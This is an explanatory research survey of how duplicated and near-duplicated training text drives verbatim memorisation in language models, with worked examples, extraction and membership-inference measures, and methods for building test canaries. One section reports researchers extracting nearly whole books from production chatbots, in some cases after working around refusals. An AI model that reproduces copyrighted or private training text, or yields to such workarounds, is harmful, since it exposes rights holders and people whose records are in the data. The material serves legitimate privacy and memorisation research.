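# Near-duplicate training data and verbatim memorisation in language models: why it happens and how to test it

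## Memorisation, extraction and duplicated training text

A language model is a program that predicts text, trained on a large collection of documents called the training corpus. Much of what it writes appears in none of those documents, but it can also reproduce their text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Given the opening of a famous novel or a common software licence, a model may continue verbatim for a sentence, a page or, in extreme cases, a whole book. One of the best-established causes of memorisation is repetition. The more copies of a text the corpus contains, the more readily the model reproduces it. Near-duplicates, which are slightly different versions of a text (some researchers call them "fuzzy duplicates"), also add to the memorisation of the original, and corpora collected from the web contain a great many of them.

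### How a model learns from text

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Fifty tokens of English prose are roughly 37 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 0.4 and "sofa" 0.1. To generate text, a program picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Under sampling, it picks each token at random, weighted by its probability.

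The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. A 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.005 if each token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.6 if each has a probability of 0.99. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly when sampling unless it assigns almost every token a probability close to 1.

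Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its predictions, so as to lower its loss. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every correct token 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A low loss may mean that the text is so ordinary that any competent model would predict it, or that the training corpus included it. Much of the work of measuring memorisation is distinguishing these two cases.

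Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on corpora that can run to trillions of tokens. Continued pretraining takes a finished model and applies the same next-token training to new text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, did this with 100 public-domain books, about 8.8 million tokens. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or handling medical records, and usually needs far less data. The boundary between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is loose. In *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper from the same work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) trained a model for one pass on 100 books and called it fine-tuning.

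### What counts as memorised

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights encode that text in some form. Extraction happens when somebody prompts the model and it outputs the text. A model can memorise a text that no known prompt will extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, add a third term, regurgitation, for a near-exact copy that the model produces whether or not the user wanted one.

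Researchers mostly measure memorisation through extraction, because they can't read a text directly from the weights. The usual definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The prefix and the target are commonly 50 tokens each, and a match at every token counts as verbatim memorisation.

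This test is sometimes oddly strict. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe prompting Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Its greedy continuation matched the book except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. The book's exact text was almost as probable (0.143 against 0.148), but a verbatim test counts the greedy output as a failure. Near-verbatim memorisation covers such cases by allowing the output to differ slightly from the training text. Three measures of this difference recur in the literature.

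- **Hamming distance** is the number of positions at which two equally long texts differ. "The cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" are at distance 1.
- **Levenshtein distance** is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. "The cat sat down now" and "so the cat sat down" are at Levenshtein distance 2 (insert "so", delete "now"), although their Hamming distance is 5, because the insertion shifts every word along by one.
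- **BLEU** is a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, usually n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) of length one to four. "The cat sat on a mat" scores 0.54 against "the cat sat on the mat".

Changed words lower a BLEU score more in a short sentence than in a long one. Changing one word in the middle of a 50-word passage gives a score of about 0.95, and four well-spaced changes still give about 0.79. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) counted an output as memorised when its BLEU score against the true continuation exceeded 0.75. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may over-count as well as under-count.

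The length of a match matters as much as its closeness, because any fluent model will produce five-word sequences that also occur in some book. Cooper gives 50 tokens as the field's minimum for a valid extraction claim, and on that basis disputes the headline result of the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The paper reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but that figure pooled matches as short as five words over 100 attempts per excerpt, using prompts that summarised the passage. Cooper accepts that the paper also contains genuine extractions, some of them hundreds of words long.

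Short matches can be misleading evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the open model OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages from its training data and with comparable passages from outside it. The model completed ten-token endings of the outside passages about 24% as often as those of the training passages. It cannot have memorised text it never trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict anyway. A memorisation score therefore means little without the same score on matched, unseen text for comparison.

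A membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given text was in the training data, includes that comparison. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is low. A common refinement divides this loss by a second model's loss on the same text, to correct for text that any model would find easy to predict. Researchers report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test ranks a random trained-on text above a random unseen one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two trained-on texts have losses of 2.0 and 2.4 and two unseen texts have losses of 2.2 and 2.9, the trained-on text has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The test can detect memorisation too weak for the model to reproduce the text, which makes it useful with small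 models and few copies. Researchers often run it on canaries, artificial texts placed in the training data for this purpose.

### Exact copies, edited copies and paraphrases

A corpus can repeat a text in several ways. In this example, the reference record is a ten-word sentence from which the other versions derive.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference record | The clinic on Mill Street opens at nine on weekdays. |
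| Exact duplicate | The clinic on Mill Street opens at nine on weekdays. |
| Token-edited near-duplicate | The clinic on Mill Road opens at nine on weekdays. |
| Paraphrase | From Monday to Friday, patients can visit the Mill Street surgery from 9 a.m. |

The edited version keeps nine of the ten words in place but gives a different address. The paraphrase gives the right address and hours, but the longest run of words it shares with the original is "Mill Street". A person would probably call the paraphrase the better copy. A model could in principle pick up on either shared wording or shared meaning, but the models researchers have tested so far respond mainly to shared wording.

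### Repetition as a driver

Early work on memorisation mostly collected examples. In one attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, researchers identified about 600 memorised passages by hand. In 2022 two groups set out to measure what made a model likely to reproduce a passage.

Carlini and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, and the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public corpus used to train them. Because a random sample of the Pile would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text, they drew 1,000 sequences for each combination of length and number of occurrences, roughly 500,000 in all. They prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. They found three log-linear relationships, meaning that each time the cause is multiplied by a given factor, the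 effect rises by about the same number of percentage points.

The first factor was model size. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the sequences. The second was the number of copies, which ranged from 2 to about 900. Models seldom reproduced a string that occurred only a few times, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the count. The third was prompt length. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a good deal of memorised text appears only when the person prompting the model already has a long stretch of it.

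To check whether larger models are simply better at guessing, the group gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The pattern was less consistent in other model families. Google trained T5 to fill in gaps rather than to continue text, and a T5 model with 3 billion weights memorised only 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 also reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196, because the first group consisted largely of whitespace, which is easy to predict at any count. Meta's OPT models, which had trained on a partly different and deduplicated corpus, showed the same trends, but orders of magnitude weaker. A given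 number of copies therefore doesn't produce a fixed rate of memorisation, because the rate also depends on what the text is and how the developers prepared the corpus.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied memorisation from an attacker's perspective in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They let models of up to 1.5 billion weights generate text with no prompt from the training data, and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. The frequency rose much faster than the number of copies: a sequence with 10 copies appeared on average about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The models hardly ever generated text that occurred only once in the training data. Membership inference did little better than guessing on such text, but reached an AUC of 0.90 on heavily repeated text.

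The log-linear rise and the thousandfold jump are compatible because they describe different quantities. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of texts a model can complete when given the right beginning, which cannot exceed 100%. The jump found by Kandpal and colleagues is in how often a model generates a text unprompted. This frequency can increase far more because a modest gain in probability at each token multiplies over the whole sequence.

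### Books from production models

These were small models by present standards, and companies have since added safeguards to their products, including refusals and filters meant to block copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial systems from 2025 would still reproduce long passages from books: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each system the first sentence or two of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and compared the output with the book. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

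Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The longest single passage was 9,070 words. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers worked around their refusals. The researchers also extracted nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training.

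Most of the runs, however, recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers had mainly picked titles that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily. Settings differed between systems, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The variation between books is consistent with earlier results for open-weight models. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, tested 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied greatly with both the model and the book.

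Such results matter legally. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The privacy concern is that someone could extract a phone number or a health record in the same way.

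But recovering a chapter doesn't show how it got into the weights. The four companies have not published their training data, so nobody outside can count the copies of *Harry Potter* in it. The data may have included complete files of the book, other editions with small changes, and long quotations on fan sites. Any mixture of these could have produced the same output.

An open corpus does not settle the matter either. Both 2022 studies counted only identical copies. Kandpal and colleagues did so deliberately, since an attacker after a social security number needs it exactly right. When Shilov and colleagues searched the Pile in 2024, they found that almost 30% of its duplicated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10% of the sequences, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A passage recorded as having 20 copies may therefore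 also have had 20 near-duplicates in training, whose effect would have been attributed to the exact copies. Heavily repeated text is also unusual (licences, page templates, those runs of whitespace), which further complicates the comparison.

To separate these influences, a researcher has to control what goes into training. The researcher generates new texts that the model has almost certainly never trained on, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. Each included text gets a chosen number of exact or edited copies, and the excluded texts serve as the comparison. Shilov and colleagues (2026) used this design with 200 canaries of 100 tokens each, and repeated the training with each number of exact copies from one to ten. This let them express the effect of a single near-duplicate as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

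## Why slightly different copies teach a model the same text

An edited copy strengthens a model's memory of the original because training works on one token at a time. Training raises the probability of each token that actually comes next, without checking whether documents match, so two texts that agree at most positions adjust the weights in mostly the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains the same question five times, each time with a 50-token answer. One copy of the answer is intact, and each of the other four has one token, at a random position, replaced by a random other token. At any position, each edited copy has the original token with a probability of 49/50, or 0.98. On average, the original token is the target in 1 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.92 of the five copies. Five exact copies would give 5, so by this count the edits barely reduce how often the model is trained to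 predict the original token.

The edits affect the context more. The model predicts each token from everything before it, so a wrong token at position 20 is also part of the context for positions 21 to 50. On average, 24.5 of the 50 tokens in an edited copy come after the edit. If we count only copies where the original token follows an unedited context, the average drops from 4.92 copies to 2.96. The count falls over the course of the answer, from 4.92 at the first token to 3 at the 25th and 1 at the last.

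How much the edited copies help therefore depends on how the model responds to a context with one wrong token. The extremes are two imaginary models: an exact-match model, which treats every distinct context as unrelated to the others, and a tolerant model, which ignores stray tokens altogether. Both fit the training data perfectly, meaning their probabilities equal the proportions in the copies they learned from.

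Suppose the four edits fall on the 10th, 20th, 30th and 40th tokens. Only two copies match the original through the 39th token, the intact one and the one edited at the 40th. The exact-match model therefore gives the original 40th token a probability of 1/2. The tolerant model gives it 4/5, because it pools all five copies and four of them have that token. Over all four edited positions, the exact-match model has a probability of 0.20 of sampling the original answer, and the tolerant model 0.41. Under greedy decoding, the tolerant model reproduces the answer exactly, because the original token is the most probable one at every position.

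Real models fall between the two. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens in a 100-token record, each edited copy had about 60% of the effect of an exact copy.

The example only works if the edits are random. If all four edited copies had the same changed token in the same place, as happens when a later edition corrects a misprint, that token would be the target in four of the five copies and the model would learn the new version instead.

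### Adjustments that point the same way

The example assumes that training on one copy lowers the loss on another. How much it does so depends on the direction of the adjustment that training makes to the weights. This adjustment is a list of numbers, one per weight, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. For any text, one direction lowers the loss fastest, and the closer an adjustment points to that direction, the more it lowers the loss.

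Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, turn this into a measurement. They split the change in loss on a text *x* that results from training on a text *z* into three factors:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert \cdot \lVert u(z)\rVert \cdot \cos(\Phi(x), u(z))$$

The first is how sensitive the loss on *x* is to changes in the weights, and the second is the size of the adjustment that *z* produces. The third is alignment, which runs from −1 to 1. Training on *z* lowers the loss on *x* when alignment is positive and raises it when alignment is negative.

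The group applied this to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many intermediate versions. At each version, they inserted a sequence into a batch of training text and calculated the resulting adjustment. In the model with one billion weights, sequences that the finished model had memorised aligned better with their own copies than unmemorised sequences did with theirs. Alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the corpus, about 0.25 for rarer memorised ones, and about 0.18 for unmemorised ones. Each category contained only 32 sequences.

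The results also suggest why some texts need repetition. For the frequently repeated sequences, alignment with the rest of the training data turned negative early on and kept falling. Training on other text kept undoing what the model had learned about these sequences, and further copies restored it. An edited copy should restore much of it too, because it has nearly the same targets. This last point is an inference, because the measurements compare a sequence with exact copies of itself.

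### When the original is missing

Near-duplicates can strengthen a model's memorisation of an original that is also in the training data, which is called amplification. They can also enable reconstruction, where the model produces an original that is absent from the data, using only flawed versions of it. Shilov and colleagues always included the intact record among the training copies, so their figures describe amplification.

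The worked example shows how much harder it is to reconstruct the original text when the intact answer is removed. The table gives the probability of the original token at each edited position.

| Edited position | Exact-match model, original present | Tolerant model, original present | Exact-match model, original absent | Tolerant model, original absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
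| 20th | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 30th | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 40th | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0 | 3/4 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.32 |

Without the intact copy, the exact-match model cannot produce the original answer, because every remaining copy has an error in its first 40 tokens. The tolerant model is barely affected and still reproduces the answer perfectly under greedy decoding. If real models can reconstruct a text this way, they must be able to learn from contexts that contain errors.

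Slightly different copies of a text can teach a model that text, at least under favourable conditions. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each: part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They generated 2,000 noisy versions of each text and fine-tuned five models on them, two from Google's Gemma-2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They then prompted each model with the first half of the clean text and compared its output with the second half.

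In one set of tests, random tokens replaced the original ones at positions that differed from version to version. Even the smallest model completed Karpathy's post when every token had a 50% chance of replacement. At that rate, a run of ten untouched tokens begins at any given point in only about one in a thousand versions, so the model had effectively never trained on a clean copy of its prompt. But each original token was in place in about half the versions, while the random tokens rarely matched one another. Most settings needed fewer than 1,000 versions, and larger models generally did better.

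Another set of tests kept one unbroken chunk of the text in each version and filled the rest with random tokens. The chunks overlapped and together covered the whole text. Models mostly failed to join 25-token chunks, and only some succeeded with 100-token chunks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of noise. A 25-token chunk leaves nine-tenths of a 250-token text random, compared with half in the hardest replacement test. Making the chunks overlap more had little effect.

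The conditions favoured reconstruction. The models trained only on hundreds of versions of one text, and Karpathy's post is repetitive (nearly every line ends with "Tokenization"), which probably helped. The experiment shows that reconstruction is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary pretraining. The same paper also reports natural cases, in which models completed passages even though the training data no longer contained an exact copy.

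### Why near-duplicates weaken goldfish loss

Reconstruction is a problem for goldfish loss, a training method designed to prevent verbatim recall. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The model receives the whole text as input, but the loss leaves out about one token in *k*, so training never teaches the model to predict those tokens in that passage. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict each omitted token without that training, and one wrong prediction usually makes its output diverge from the original.

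A little uncertainty at each gap makes a long passage much less likely to be reproduced verbatim. If a model gives every token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999, it will sample 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. If training leaves out a third of the tokens and the model gives those a probability of 0.95, it will succeed about 1% of the time. In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model memorised 84 of the articles verbatim when trained with the ordinary loss and none when trained with goldfish loss at *k* = 4.

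For this to work, the gaps have to fall in the same places in every copy. Otherwise a token skipped in one copy counts in another, and the model eventually learns every token. Hans and colleagues therefore choose the gaps with a hash, a function that turns a run of tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The hash of the preceding tokens (they suggest 13) determines whether each token counts, so identical passages get identical gaps.

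Changing one token in a passage changes the hash for the next 13 positions, so training skips a different set of tokens there. With *k* = 4, a token in that stretch that training skipped in the original has a three-in-four chance of counting towards the loss in the edited copy. With enough copies edited in different places, the model would train on every token.

Liu and colleagues call their result a counter-case to goldfish loss. Their models completed texts even though every version was missing some tokens, because different versions were missing different ones. The task was also harder in one respect, because Liu and colleagues replaced each missing token with a random one, whereas goldfish loss leaves a skipped token in the text, where it can still help the model predict later ones. But the researchers did not train a model with goldfish loss, so their experiment bears on the principle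 behind it rather than on the method as developers use it.

Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss, works well against memorisation of exact copies. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models on repeated passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. It used Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. After 128 exposures, a model with 8 billion weights trained with the standard loss scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, even though it left out only 2% of tokens.

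*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on two open models trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, describes using goldfish loss at full scale. The developers planted Gutenberg passages in the corpus up to 128 times each. On average, the models reproduced these no better than unplanted passages, with Rouge-L scores of about 0.18 for both. But 22 of the 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from canonical works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also occur many times in the web part of the corpus, often with different line breaks.

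Line breaks are tokens, and *Apertus* used a hash of the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to skip in training. The planted passages had a line break roughly every 21.5 tokens, so almost any stretch of 50 contained two or more. A web version with different line breaks would give different hashes nearly everywhere, and the model could learn from one version the tokens skipped in the other. This is a good explanation of the 22 failures, though the evidence is observational. People quote famous works in many ways, but the corpus may also contain far more copies of them than of the other books.

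### Noise in the context alone

A wrong token in a near-duplicate is a wrong target once, and it also corrupts the context for the tokens that follow. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, tested a technique that has only the second effect. Random-token replacement is meant to limit the damage when developers who are short of text train on the same data many times. In their tests, each input token had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random one on every pass, but the model still had to predict the original next token.

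For their most controlled tests, Shin and Kim used artificial sequences of 1,024 symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They trained models of about 272 million weights from scratch on two million tokens, for about 65 passes through the data. To measure extraction, they gave a model at least 1,024 tokens of clean training text and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They repeated this for three sources, from highly predictable to almost random.

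| Predictability of the source | Spans extracted without replacement | Spans extracted with replacement | Loss on unseen text without replacement | Loss on unseen text with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 90% | 4.06 | 4.40 |
| Medium | 55% | 79% | 10.02 | 7.32 |
| Low | 40% | 56% | 12.47 | 9.48 |

Replacement raised verbatim extraction on all three sources. No model reproduced any span of unseen text, so the extracted spans were not lucky guesses. On the two less predictable sources, replacement also made the models better at predicting unseen text, so a developer who looked only at the loss on that text would have wrongly concluded that replacement was reducing memorisation.

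In the amplification tests by Shilov and colleagues, which used ordinary-looking text, copies with replaced tokens counted for less than exact copies. Shin and Kim's experiment does not show that edited copies count for more in general, because its targets were always correct, which is not true of real near-duplicates, and they measured extraction only on the artificial data.

Shin and Kim offer no mechanism for the rise in extraction, but their analysis does show what noise in the context demands of a model. If the model sees only the previous token, *c*, and cannot tell whether it is genuine, the best prediction is a blend:

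$$Q_c = \alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi$$

Here α is the probability that *c* is genuine, *P* is the correct prediction if it is, and π is the average frequency of each token in the corpus. The model has to hedge, which makes it less accurate when the context is clean. But in a longer context, if 40 earlier tokens all fit a familiar passage and one does not, the odd one is probably noise, and the model can continue the passage with confidence. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that replacement raised extraction because it pushed the models to recognise their place in the training text from many earlier tokens instead of relying on the last one.

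### Does attention filter out the noise?

Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model might ignore inserted tokens through attention, the component these models use to draw on earlier parts of a text. For each prediction, attention gives every earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores contribute more. The researchers hypothesise that, during training on near-duplicates, the model learns to give inserted tokens low scores and so links the original tokens on either side of them. They say this remains to be shown.

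Their insertion tests prompted the idea. Copies with one random token after every 20 original ones had 0.83 of the effect of an exact copy, compared with 0.48 when the same 20-token pieces were scattered separately through the training data. The model must therefore connect the pieces across the random tokens. In a standard language model, only attention carries information from one position to another, so it must be involved in some way. It is unclear whether the model learns to suppress the random tokens, as the hypothesis holds, or has enough original tokens to draw on that one random token makes little difference.

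Some evidence favours the second possibility. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab studied how models continue the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which most models of around 7 billion weights have memorised. They replaced the model's internal state at one position at a time with states from unrelated prompts, to find which parts of the context each word depended on. In "thank you very much", the word "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, but "much" depended only on "very" and "thank". A wrong token further back would not affect a prediction like that, so the model would not need to filter it out.

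The model also gave the same continuation when the researchers changed a word that did matter, the family's name, to Weasley or Slytherin, apparently because the prediction relied on a general association with the *Harry Potter* books. However, they changed the prompt after training, and a model whose output survives such changes might still learn less from altered training copies.

Eichin and colleagues' results suggest looking mainly in the lower layers. They found a small set of weights, mostly in those layers, that strongly influenced memorised sequences early in training. The weights were in both the attention components and the MLPs (the parts of a model that process each position separately), and altering them in the finished model removed the memorisation. A direct test of the attention hypothesis would train a model on near-duplicates and check whether, during training, the scores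 of inserted tokens fall as memorisation of the original rises.

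## How to make near-duplicates of a record

A controlled test of memorisation needs near-duplicates at a known distance from their original. A researcher makes them in five steps:

1. Choose or generate the original records.
2. Fix their length, counted in tokens of the model under test.
3. Choose a type of edit, the number of tokens it affects and their positions.
4. Generate the copies.
5. Measure the distance of each copy from its original, and replace any faulty copies.

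The distance matters because "near-duplicate" can mean very different things. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, define a near-duplicate of a text *x* as any text *x′* for which

$$0 < d(x, x') < \varepsilon$$

where *d* is a distance such as Levenshtein distance and ε is a limit that the researcher sets. In their own experiment, each near-duplicate differed from the original by a single token. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, used the same term for texts that shared only 20% of their tokens with the original. In the example they print, a sentence about quantum doughnuts turns into gibberish, with "might" and "theoretical" the only whole words left. They chose such distant copies because developers usually remove close ones before training.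 A result about either kind of copy says little about the other.

### Choosing or generating the originals

Shilov and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic canaries with Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sampled each text from an empty prompt and cut it at 100 tokens. They kept only texts that were also exactly 100 tokens long when split by the tokeniser of the model they were about to train, since different models often use different tokenisers. They ran the experiment five times, with a new set of 200 canaries each time.

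The researchers sampled the canaries at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to about 0.64 and 0.36, and a temperature of 5 to about 0.57 and 0.43. Canaries sampled at temperature 1 mostly read like ordinary text, while those sampled at 5 are close to nonsense. The researchers repeated their main test with canaries sampled at 2.5 and 5, and near-duplicates had much the same relative effect.

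Synthetic canaries are new to the model and all come from the same source, so the trained and untrained ones don't differ in style, subject or date. The researcher can also control how predictable they are. Shilov and colleagues (2024) kept only canaries with a perplexity between 90 and 100. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 95 corresponds to a loss of about 4.55. At that perplexity, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 95 equally likely tokens. Length and perplexity both correlate with memorisation, so holding them steady reduces the variation between canaries.

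Real records are better when the researcher is studying a particular kind of text. Synthetic prose usually has no question to use as a prompt and no fact for the model to get right, so Meeus and colleagues used real questions and answers. Real texts also come with natural near-duplicates, whose variation random edits only approximate. Shilov and colleagues took 300 sequences that each occurred at least about 100 times in SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. For 50 of them, they found at least nine near-duplicates within a given range of distances, enough to repeat the canary test. Near-duplicates in the corpus included software licences with small formatting differences and Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a single template.

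The main risk with real text is that the model has already trained on it, so a researcher should pick texts that appeared after the model's training data ended. Shilov and colleagues filtered out easily predicted text by excluding any 100-token sequence with fewer than 46 different tokens, which removed the most repetitive 5%. Studies of private data can use invented records in a realistic format to avoid exposing anyone.

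### The edits

Suppose the record is the question "When does the ferry to Brindle Island leave?" and the answer "The green ferry leaves Oster harbour for Brindle Island every morning at seven and returns before dark except on Sundays." The answer has 20 words, all different, and for simplicity each word counts as one token. The edits change only the answer, because the question will later serve as the prompt.

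The last two columns of the table show how many of the original's 19 two-word sequences and 17 four-word sequences also occur in the copy. Hamming distance applies only to copies of the same length as the original. The counts ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Edit | Copy of the answer | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance | Two-word sequences kept | Four-word sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
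| Replacement, random words | The green ferry leaves pencil harbour for Brindle Island every morning at seven and returns quartz dark except on Sundays. | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Replacement, plausible words | The green ferry leaves Sydney harbour for Brindle Island every morning at seven and returns after dark except on Sundays. | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Insertion | The green ferry leaves Oster velvet harbour for Brindle Island every cactus morning at seven and returns marble before dark except on Sundays. | n/a | 3 | 16 | 8 |
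| Shuffling | The green ferry leaves Oster morning at seven and returns harbour for Brindle Island every before dark except on Sundays. | 10 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Removal from the end | The green ferry leaves Oster harbour for Brindle Island every morning at seven and returns before | n/a | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Scattered removal | The green leaves Oster harbour for Island every morning at seven returns before dark on Sundays. | n/a | 4 | 11 | 3 |
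| Paraphrase | Every day but Sunday, a green boat sets off from Oster for Brindle Island at 7 a.m., coming back before nightfall. | n/a | 20 | 2 | 0 |

**Replacement** picks *R* positions at random and puts a different token in each. Shilov and colleagues tried eight values of *R*, from 1 to 75, on their 100-token canaries. The substitute can be any token in the vocabulary, but this usually makes the sentence incoherent. For more natural copies, they used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They blanked out a token, had RoBERTa rank all 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary for the gap, and drew the substitute at random from the top *k*. The default *k* was 10 in the 2026 study and 50 in the 2024 one. RoBERTa fills each gap with the rest of the original still in place, so two neighbouring substitutes may each fit the original but not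 each other. In the 2024 measurements, copies became less predictable as *R* grew, and did so faster with a larger *k*.

**Insertion** adds random tokens but keeps every original token in order. The researcher cuts the record into n-grams of equal length and puts a fixed number of random tokens between neighbouring n-grams, drawing new ones for each copy. A 100-token canary cut into 20-token n-grams has four gaps, so one random token per gap adds four tokens and ten per gap add 40. If the canary is cut into single tokens, one random token per gap adds 99.

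**Shuffling** also cuts the record into n-grams but changes their order, leaving the tokens within each n-gram alone. Kendall tau distance measures how much the order has changed:

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens and Δ is the number of token pairs whose order is reversed in the copy. τ is 0 when the copy keeps the original order and 1 when it exactly reverses it. In the example, the second and third blocks of five words have swapped places, so each word in one block has changed order with each word in the other. This reverses 25 of the 190 pairs, which gives a τ of 0.13.

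Shilov and colleagues used pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and generated shuffled copies until they had enough at each value of τ. The length of the pieces limits which values are possible. In a 100-token canary split into ten-token pieces, the smallest change is to swap two neighbouring pieces, which gives a τ of 0.02, and the largest is to reverse the order of the pieces, which gives 0.91. When the pieces are short, random shuffling rarely gives low values. Nearly all random orders of 50 two-token pieces have a τ between 0.35 and 0.65, so a researcher who wants 0.1 should start from the original and make a limited number of swaps.

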